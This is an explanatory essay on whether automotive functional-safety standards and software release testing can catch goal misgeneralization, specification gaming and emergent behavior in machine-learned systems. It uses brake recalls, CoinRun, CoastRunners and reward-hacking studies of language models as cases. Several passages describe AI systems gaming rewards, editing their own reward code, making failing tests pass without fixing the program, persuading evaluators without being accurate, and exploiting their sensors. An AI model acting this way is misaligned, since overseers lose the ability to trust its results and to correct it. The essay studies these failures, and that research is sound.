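# Can functional safety and quality processes catch misbehavior in machine-learned systems?

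## Safety standards, quality gates and what it means to catch a failure

Manufacturers and software companies use functional safety and quality assurance to keep faulty products from harming people. Engineers list the ways a product could do damage, write down what each part must do, test the parts and then the whole, and fix what still goes wrong in service. The record is good. In commercial jet aviation, for example, the risk of a fatal accident in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

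Companies now apply the same routines to products with a learned component, a part whose behavior comes from training on data or rewards rather than from written instructions. Examples are software that spots pedestrians in camera images and the language model behind a chatbot. Such systems can misbehave without any part breaking. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to fit its training. In specification gaming, it meets the literal terms of its reward or test while defeating the purpose. Emergent behavior is behavior that nobody designed and that did not appear in tests of the separate parts.

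Engineers disagree about how much of established safety practice applies to machine learning. The National Academies committee accepts that established processes can deal with general risks, but finds that most knowledge about software safeguards does not fit machine learning, because nobody develops a learned component from a specification. An error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering must fail less often than about once in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mislabeling a photograph is very different from a brake failure, but the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

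Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) survey research, standards and regulation in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* and conclude that current methods cannot meet the challenges of AI systems. They still expect those methods to be adapted gradually, and note that existing functional safety standards already contain elements of what they propose. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, similarly argues that new practices should develop as the old standards did, slowly and by consensus, with data scientists and safety engineers working them out together.

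### How a learned component is made

A programmer writes the rules for a conventional antilock brake controller. If a wheel slips while the driver brakes, the controller reduces the pressure at that wheel, and when the wheel grips again, the pressure can rise. A second engineer can read these rules and check whether they match the requirement.

Developers train a pedestrian detector on examples instead of writing such a rule. They choose a model, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and collect examples, such as images that people have labeled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A training program runs the examples through the model and computes the loss, a score for how wrong the answers are. It then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the program looks for the parameters θ that minimize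 the sum of L(h(x; θ), u) over all the examples, where h is the model, L is the loss, x is an image and u is its correct label.

Other kinds of training use a different signal in place of labels. In reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error, and the training program adjusts it to collect more reward. Developers usually train language models first to predict the next word in very large collections of text, then train them further for particular tasks.

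Developers choose the data, the model and the measure of error, and the component's behavior follows from these choices. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why that behavior may differ from what the developers wanted. The chosen family of functions may contain no good match for the task, the training examples are only a sample of the situations in which the component will be used, and the search for good parameters may stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbors. The National Academies committee points out that even a component that makes no errors on its training examples is not guaranteed to be right on new ones. Engineers cannot yet tell where a component will fail by reading its parameters.

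Retraining also complicates safety records. When a developer takes a ready-made, validated model and trains it further for a new task, its parameters change, and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the earlier validation no longer holds.

### The processes and what each one examines

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which it treats as freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software parts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to deal with random hardware failures and with systematic ones, such as a design mistake present in every copy (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). According to ISO's (2018) summary of the part on safety management, the standard does not cover how well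 a system performs when nothing is broken. A third edition is at the working-draft stage.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. While revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, engineers recognized that a car could violate a safety goal even with every part in working order, for instance because glare from a low sun degrades a camera's image. The resulting standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or performance. Its main users are developers of driver assistance and automated driving.

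ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers AI inside road vehicles, chiefly machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO already lists both it and ISO 21448 for revision. It addresses how inadequate outputs or errors from an AI element, such as a trained model, could make the whole vehicle unsafe. It also describes properties that developers can use in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

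ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it applies to an organization and how it runs its processes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving the way an organization manages AI. Any company or public body that provides or uses AI can adopt it, whatever its size, including both a bank that buys a chatbot and the laboratory that trained it.

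Ordinary software release testing has no single standard. A company runs each new version through a series of checks, and the version must pass some of these, called release gates, before it reaches users. Many software teams work in a continuous loop known as DevOps. They build, test, release and monitor a product, then use what they observe to build the next version. AI developers have adopted much of this routine for new models.

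### The V-model

ISO 26262, like much of safety engineering, is based on a V-shaped model of development. Engineers work down the left arm from the general to the specific, starting with what the vehicle must do, such as stop when the driver presses the brake pedal. From this they derive requirements for the braking system, then for each component, for example how the control module must respond to a signal from the pedal sensor. At the bottom, programmers write the code and hardware engineers design the circuits.

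On the right arm, testers work back up, checking each level against the requirements set at the level opposite. They first check individual pieces of software against the component requirements. They then connect the components and check the braking system, and finally they put the system in a car and check whether the car stops as it should. Engineers keep a record linking every requirement to its tests, so they can trace a failed test to a particular requirement and see which requirements have no tests.

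The arrangement saves money as well as lives, since a mistake in the requirements costs far more to correct once the product is finished. It depends on people being able to write the requirements down. For a pedestrian detector they can do this near the top of the V, where the requirement might be to detect people on the road in time to brake. Further down, training data determines much of the behavior that written instructions would determine in conventional software.

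### Where law and customers come in

ISO cannot force anyone to follow its standards. In the car industry, the law mainly regulates the finished vehicle. A new model must satisfy national and international rules before it goes on sale, but there is no general certification for the individual pieces of equipment inside it. Delseny and colleagues describe manufacturers as adopting ISO 26262 voluntarily, partly for commercial advantage. The pressure to adopt it often comes from customers. ISO 26262 includes requirements for relations between customers and suppliers, so a carmaker that follows it has reason to write those requirements into its contracts, and a supplier that declines them may lose the business.

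Binding rules are usually narrower. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135 sets brake requirements for cars and other light vehicles up to 3,500 kilograms. Some binding rules now cover automated driving directly. In June 2020 a United Nations body adopted a regulation on automated lane keeping, at first only for speeds up to 60 km/h on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

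ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, although a certificate from an outside auditor may help a company win customers. European standards bodies have since adopted it as a European standard, and SIST published the Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May. Release testing depends largely on company policy, contracts and any rules specific to the product's sector.

### Four meanings of "catch"

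People who say that a process catches failures may mean one of four things. They may mean that engineers foresee a failure and list it as a possible hazard before anyone builds the product. They may mean that a test or review exposes the problem before release. They may also mean that the process limits the harm, so that a failure in use does little damage even if nobody predicted it. Finally, they may mean that the company finds the failure in use, through complaints, monitoring data or accident reports, and then repairs the products already sold.

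These do not always occur together. A backup brake can protect a driver from a fault that no analyst anticipated, and a hazard can stay on the list for years without anyone writing the test that would expose it. Conventional brake electronics provide examples of all four.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) shows how analysts try to foresee failures. The study, done for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, applied the opening phase of ISO 26262 to a typical brake system with antilock and stability functions. The analysts identified nine hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including insufficient deceleration, and considered them across 201 driving situations. In one situation, a driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at between 40 and 100 km/h and loses control of the car's forward motion. The analysts rated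 the possible injuries as life-threatening, the situation as common and the outcome as difficult to control, which together give the highest risk class, ASIL D. Insufficient deceleration received the same class. The ratings required judgment, and two analysts could not agree on how controllable the situation was for unintended acceleration.

Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals from the hazards. One was to prevent insufficient or lost braking. They then examined 86 ways parts of the system could fail and 195 faults that could cause those failures, and derived 198 requirements for the control module, sensors, power supply and other parts.

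Those requirements are also the starting point for finding faults before release. The study outlines 11 example test scenarios and lists faults for engineers to simulate in them. A test team can disturb a sensor or the control module during a braking maneuver and check whether the car still meets the safety goal. If it does not, engineers correct the design before any customer drives the car. The 11 scenarios are a small fraction of what a real system might need, according to the study.

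Two Ford recalls in 2025 concerned an electronic brake booster supplied by Bosch. The trade outlet Automotive Dive explains that the unit replaces the traditional vacuum booster with an electric motor that adds to the force of the driver's foot. In the smaller recall, of 679 vehicles, manufacturing variations in a chip could switch the booster into its fail-safe mode unnecessarily. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025) records that Ford had not seen the problem in development or testing. The variation was within the specified limits and mattered only in certain operating conditions.

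The fail-safe mode nevertheless limited the harm. The front brakes still worked by unassisted hydraulic pressure, and the electric parking brake helped slow the rear wheels. Warning lights, messages and a sound alerted the driver. Ford treated the problem as a safety defect because stopping distances could increase, but the driver could still stop the vehicle. By mid-November, Ford knew of no accidents or injuries.

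The larger recall is a fairly complete example of finding and fixing a fault in use. On May 14, 2025, a Ford team identified a company lease vehicle that had lost its brake boost and stored a diagnostic trouble code, a standardized record of a malfunction. Engineers searched data from connected vehicles for the same code, read the logs from the time of each incident and spoke to drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025) attributes the failure to a dip and recovery in the vehicle's voltage, which caused a brief current surge that exceeded a monitoring limit and shut down the booster motor. The monitor, itself a protective device, had reacted to a normal but infrequent disturbance.

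By July 11 Ford knew of 37 warranty claims and one alleged low-speed crash, without injuries. Its reviewers determined that the affected vehicles still complied with the federal brake standards, but the company recalled 312,120 of them and estimated that 1 percent had the defect. The remedy was new software, delivered over the air or at a dealer, that keeps the booster working through a voltage disturbance. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026) shows 186,831 repaired vehicles in the first quarterly report, from October 2025, and 287,314 by July 2026, or about 92 percent of those recalled.

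## Goal misgeneralization, specification gaming and emergent behavior

When Ford's brake boosters shut down in 2025, the cars stored a trouble code that engineers could search for across the fleet. A learned component can misbehave without leaving such a trace. The hardware works, the program runs as written, and the behavior may look as skilled as ever while leading to the wrong result.

Most errors are simpler than goal misgeneralization. Some are random and others come from a missing ability, but neither kind involves pursuing a goal. A pedestrian detector that occasionally misses a person for no discernible reason makes random errors, and testers can estimate how often by trying enough images. A detector trained without any pictures of snow may fail whenever it snows because it lacks the ability to detect people in those conditions.

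Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference between incompetence and goal misgeneralization with a single simulated agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they gave it a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully around the obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the outcome worse.

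### Defining goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, and its behavior must not fit that goal but must fit some other one. "Capable" means that developers could get the system to do the task with little extra tuning relative to training it from scratch. The definition requires only that an observer can describe the behavior as doing some other task well, not that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

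*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a more formal definition. It compares p_agt(τ), the probability of an agent's path τ if the agent is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), the probability of that path if the agent merely has fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a test on a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed for paths that led straight to the target's former location, and 0.07 for aimless wandering. The method becomes unworkable for large systems. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be, so a safety engineer who wanted to use it would have to set that limit.

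*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates these failures from misuse and mistakes. In misuse, a user deliberately gets a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system had no way to predict that its output would do harm, as when an AI product treated a joke as serious advice and suggested putting glue on pizza. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to be about as effective against AI mistakes as against human ones. They make no such prediction for misalignment, where the harm stems from the model or its training.

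The paper names two sources of misalignment. Specification gaming arises when the specification is wrong, so the reward or training data favor something the designers do not want. Goal misgeneralization arises when the specification does not fully determine the goal, so several goals fit the training data equally well and lead to different actions only in new situations.

A toy example by Shah, Varma and colleagues shows how easily a system can learn the wrong goal. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices, and each time she took the only non-stop flight on offer. The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that explain her choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she dislikes paying more, changing planes and flying at night. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices just as well, because the dislike of stops is enough to determine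 them. An assistant that happens to adopt the second set makes no error on its training data but will go on to book expensive night flights.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the specification was correct. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

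The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Their agent collected almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it had picked up the visible coins only because they were in its path. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

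No number of tests with the coin in its usual place could have exposed the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a level as non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for a proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Here the true goal is to get the coin, and the proxy goal is to go to the right-hand end. With the coin at that end, the best route to the end is also the best route to the coin, so the agent does the same thing and gets the same reward under either goal.

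Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the coin is somewhere unusual in a fraction α of the test levels. An agent that always reaches the right-hand end scores at least 1 − α. If α is zero, its score is perfect, however many levels testers run. If α is 1 percent, it scores at least 99 percent and would pass a requirement of 98 percent. The same problem can arise in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, then a policy that pursues the proxy can be accepted.

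Looking inside the agent would have helped only partly. Its network had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An engineer who saw this would have had good reason to be suspicious, but might have mistaken the end wall for the agent's goal, because the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

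The agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in 2 percent of the training levels, and more variety helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level in training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

These percentages do not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. Standard training went wrong in two of them until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy, but 1 percent was enough in the third. They also tested methods in which a second program keeps picking the levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, all of these methods worked with 1 percent. Such methods can search for revealing situations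 without anyone knowing the proxy in advance, but they can only amplify levels the generator can produce, and they need a correct reward in those levels. In an earlier paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to generalize correctly without any reward information from the new levels, but it too had to continue learning in levels with a moved coin.

Someone therefore has to think of moving the coin, or build a generator that moves it. The relevant difference may be as ordinary as the length of a run. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on runs of 100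 steps did not have this problem.

Such experiments are weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is, because researchers designed most of them to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, since another team had built it for a different purpose.

### CoastRunners

The best-known case of specification gaming is also from a video game. CoastRunners is a boat race, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

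The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. In this case, the shaping reward changed which strategy earned the most reward.

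The usual definition of specification gaming, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes from Krakovna and colleagues, is behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Skalse and colleagues give a mathematical counterpart, in which a proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first strictly higher and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. For example, the proxy ranks circling the lagoon above finishing the race, while the true reward ranks it below.

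Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two failures apart by looking at the reward the system was trained on. The boat scored very well on its reward, while the CoinRun agent got nothing when it ran past the coin. In principle, an automatic check of the original reward could flag the CoinRun agent as soon as someone moved the coin. The same check would have rated the boat as the best player on record. Testing the boat on more courses with the same score would not have helped, and neither would further training, because it would have rewarded better circling.

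Specification gaming can also occur when the specification is human approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them more accurate. Coding agents do much the same when they make a failing test pass without fixing the program.

### Two kinds of emergent behavior

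People use "emergent" in two different senses. In the first, parts or changes that behave acceptably alone produce something new together. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe "complex behaviors arising spontaneously from the interaction of individual agents", such as the behavior of markets, and warn of harms that nobody could have prevented by changing just one person or one AI system. Successive updates to a single model can combine in the same way. After withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI suspected that this had happened.

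In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it went to first. After the second stage, agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal did not include it. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. An engineer who tested the second stage only on a fresh agent would therefore have mispredicted the preferences of an agent trained in both stages.

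Somewhat encouragingly, the study also found that the agents' choices were coherent enough for a simple score for each object to predict the preferred one in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Brown and Young could also predict much of the behavior from the training history. If the same were true of large models, developers could foresee some of these failures, but so far the evidence comes from small mazes.

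The other kind of emergence occurs when training on one task changes behavior on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model further on synthetic documents that discussed them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models and in which the cheats worked. Models that discovered the cheats then behaved badly in unrelated tests. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the rate of bad behavior, which suggests that learning to cheat caused the increase.

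Researchers outside Anthropic had no access to the model or those environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four openly available models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on competition programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most training settings. In the other, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to use the loopholes, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

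The team checked for wider effects with Anthropic's six tests of misaligned behavior, after correcting some biases in the grading. As a control, they trained the same models the same way with the loopholes closed. In the version with synthetic documents, the Olmo models had overall misalignment scores between 5.7 and 12.8 percent after learning to cheat. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, with rates from 15 to 65 percent.

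The results were much less regular than Anthropic's. The increase over the control was clear for the larger Olmo model and less so for the smaller one, whose control had also drifted toward misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that only the cheating was consistent across models. Cheating does lead to wider misalignment in some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so a developer who finds cheating in training has to measure the wider misalignment too.

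### Borderline cases

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah, Varma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is goal misgeneralization: the training questions may have been mostly innocent, so that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. The second is specification gaming. OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been mixed, and Shah, Varma and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

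An investigator can't tell which explanation is right by talking to the model, because it would reply the same way under both. The investigator would need the training ratings. The repair depends on the answer, since in one case the developer should add harmful questions to the training data and in the other it should change the instructions to the raters. The user in this example may also be attempting misuse, but that does not explain why a model trained to be harmless complied.

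Correct feedback is not always enough to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when people train a model to be honest by evaluating its answers, it may learn to simulate the evaluator instead, even if every evaluation during training was right. This counts as goal misgeneralization because the feedback contained no errors. But once the evaluator starts to make mistakes, a model that simulates the evaluator will give the answers that the evaluator wrongly approves, which will look like specification gaming to an outsider.

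Some experiments involve several of these failures at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe work by Denison and colleagues, who trained AI systems in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as flattery. Occasionally the systems then altered their own code to change their reward. The flattery was specification gaming. Its spread to behavior the training had not covered was goal misgeneralization, and also fits the description of emergent behavior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts reward tampering in general as a form of goal misgeneralization. Because these labels overlap, they are more useful for guiding an investigation than for classifying incidents in a database.

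Misgeneralization is also hard to distinguish from incompetence, particularly in the image classifiers that matter to carmakers. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Shah, Varma and colleagues interpret this system as competently detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues think skill is hard to separate from goal in such systems. The dispute makes little difference to a tester, who would find the problem either way by showing the classifier harmless lesions with rulers beside them.

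Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is misgeneralization if the designers meant "find the line" and correct behavior if they meant "find the yellow thing", and the training reward is consistent with both. Testers can tell whether the agent failed only if someone wrote down the intended goal beforehand.

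### What a process has to observe

A process can catch one of these failures only with a particular kind of observation, and more observations of another kind will not replace it.

| Failure | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Behavior in situations where the intended goal and a plausible substitute call for different actions, with a correct measure of success in those situations |
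| Specification gaming | The result that the designers wanted, measured separately from the reward, score or test that the system was trained to satisfy |
| Emergent behavior from combined parts or changes | The complete system, with every part and change in place, interacting with the people and systems it will meet in use |
| Emergent behavior from training | Behavior on tasks unrelated to the training, compared with a version trained in the same way but without the suspected cause |

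These observations can come from a test before release or from records of use. In records of use, the failure will not appear as a crash or an error code. A log of CoinRun games would show an agent finishing level after level, and the operator would notice the problem only if the log also recorded whether the agent collected the coins. For the boat, the log would have to record whether it crossed the finish line.

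Tests for spillover from training are the hardest to plan, since the bad behavior may appear in any task. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it added tests for the behaviors it had seen by then. All of these observations also assume that the system behaves the same way outside tests, which is doubtful for models that can recognize a test.

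## ISO 26262: faults, specifications and independent safety mechanisms

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 start with how a vehicle could hurt people and work back to the parts that could cause that harm. They can list "the car does not brake in time" as a hazard without knowing what a machine-learning component has learned. The later steps are harder to apply to machine-learning components because they rely on written specifications and on faults that an analyst can find in a particular part.

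### From hazard analysis to verification

The first step is a hazard analysis of an "item", a system or function such as the brakes or automatic distance keeping. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the standard counts a source of harm as a hazard only if the item's malfunctioning behavior causes it.

Engineers then combine each hazard with driving situations and rate the combinations on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, list the classes:

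| Scale | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries; S1: light or moderate; S2: severe, survival probable; S3: life-threatening, survival uncertain |
| Exposure | E1: very low probability; E2: low; E3: medium; E4: high |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general; C1: simply controllable; C2: normally controllable; C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

Exposure is how often a vehicle is in the situation, such as heavy traffic, not how often the part fails. Engineers look up the risk class in a table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. The loss of control under hard braking that NHTSA's analysts rated ASIL D has a sum of 10. If drivers could normally control the same situation, it would be ASIL C.

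Engineers write a safety goal for each hazard that has an ASIL. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and so do the hardware and software requirements derived from it. The ASIL also determines how rigorous the work must be. For error handling in software, for example, the 2011 edition highly recommends graceful degradation, in which the system continues with reduced functions, for ASIL C and D. It highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only for ASIL D.

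Engineers also do a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part could fail and how that would affect the vehicle. Finally, testers check the results against the requirements, level by level.

### A specification made of examples

These steps assume that harm comes from a malfunction, that engineers can write down the correct behavior, and that they can check each more detailed description against the one above it. Brake electronics mostly satisfy these assumptions. Engineers can specify how quickly brake pressure must rise after the driver presses the pedal, a programmer can implement that requirement, and a tester can measure the result.

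Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo examined what happens to the standard's premises when a company uses a trained model instead. They found problems in five areas: hazard definition, fault analysis, the use of training sets, the extent to which machine learning replaces a system's architecture, and the required software techniques.

The most basic problem is that the training set takes the place of a specification. A trained model is already fitted to its training set, so checking it against the same examples verifies very little, and the CoinRun agent would have passed such a check. The National Academies committee likewise treats the data as the specification of a learned component and concludes that it will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Developers have to assume that the component will respond sensibly to inputs between its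 training examples. A level with the coin in the middle does not lie between any of the CoinRun agent's training levels, because the coin was always at the end in those levels.

Engineers can still write the top-level requirement to identify pedestrians and specify what the training data must contain, but they cannot completely define a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suspect that such categories cannot be fully specified, and recommend partial specifications instead. For example, if nobody is taller than 9 feet, software can reject any "pedestrian" above that height.

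The National Academies committee recommends that designers specify the amount of data and how it must vary, and that a separate verification team write its own data requirements. The second team might think of moving the coin when the first did not, although both could miss it.

Machine learning also makes it difficult to check safety measures one at a time. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address this problem in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In conventional software, engineers design safety measures that do not interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. In a machine-learned system, training examples added to deal with one risk may also change how the model handles others. A developer who adds pictures of cyclists at night therefore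 has to retest the model on pedestrians in daylight.

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of software. Salay and colleagues assessed those 34 for learned components and found that about 40 percent do not apply at all. One of these forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, a rule that has no meaning for a neural network. Other techniques, such as walk-throughs, in which colleagues read the code together, need adapting. Some work unchanged, including tests at the boundaries of the permitted inputs and fault injection, which for a neural network can mean breaking connections or changing parameters at random.

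Which techniques still apply matters more than how many do. Most of them examine only the component's inputs and outputs, so they find a wrong goal only if someone chooses inputs that reveal it. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply are for the lower risk classes. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier to understand, so that developers can use a method that serves the same purpose for a learned component. Their count does not cover the 2018 edition.

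They also advise against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate lane detector or route planner for engineers to check, and retraining may change any internal structure it has.

Their treatment of failures is less convincing. They argue that a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate, so engineers can analyze its failures like those of any other software. But an error rate does not show how errors cluster. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If the detector instead misses every image in 1 percent of encounters, perhaps whenever someone is pushing a bicycle, it has the same error rate but misses ten in a row in 1 percent of encounters.

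Goal misgeneralization tends to produce clustered errors, because the system fails for the same reason each time a particular situation recurs. Salay and colleagues recommend comparing several detectors with different models and training sets. This helps if the detectors make different mistakes, but not if all the training sets omit the same situation.

### A car that exploits its sensors

Salay and colleagues describe how specification gaming could arise in a car. Developers train an automated vehicle by reinforcement learning and penalize it for driving too close to other vehicles. The vehicle learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that they do not register how close it is. The researchers acknowledge that such hazards may be unique to machine learning, but argue that the hazards "can be traced to faults" and therefore fit ISO 26262.

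The hazard analysis supports them. Analysts would list "follows too closely" as a hazard for any distance-keeping function, whether the cause is a broken radar, a programming error or a badly chosen reward. In fast motorway traffic, a collision could be fatal (S3) and driving behind another car is common (E4). If nobody is watching the road, the situation is also difficult to control (C3), so the hazard would be rated ASIL D. The safety goal might be to keep enough distance to avoid a collision when the car ahead brakes hard. The analysts would have foreseen the harm, but not that the system would cause it by gaming its reward.

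The failure analysis covers the parts one by one. The radar meets its specification, which allows for weak reflections at certain angles. The computer runs the network correctly, and the network does what its training rewarded. That leaves the reward function, which bases the penalty on the measured distance, although the developers cared about the true distance. This is a design mistake, so it is reasonable to call it a systematic fault.

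To find the mistake, however, analysts would need a requirement that the reward function violates, namely that the car must not be able to gain anything by misleading its own sensors. Only someone already thinking about reward gaming would be likely to write that requirement.

The usual failure rates would also be misleading. Suppose the radar misjudges the distance in one out of 1,000 possible positions relative to the car ahead. A car that drives without regard to this weakness might spend about 0.1 percent of its time in those positions, which engineers could consider acceptable, but a car that has learned to seek them out might spend most of its time there. Fault injection may not reveal this behavior either. Testers can blind the radar and check that the car slows down, but a car that passes this test can still seek out the positions where the radar misjudges distance.

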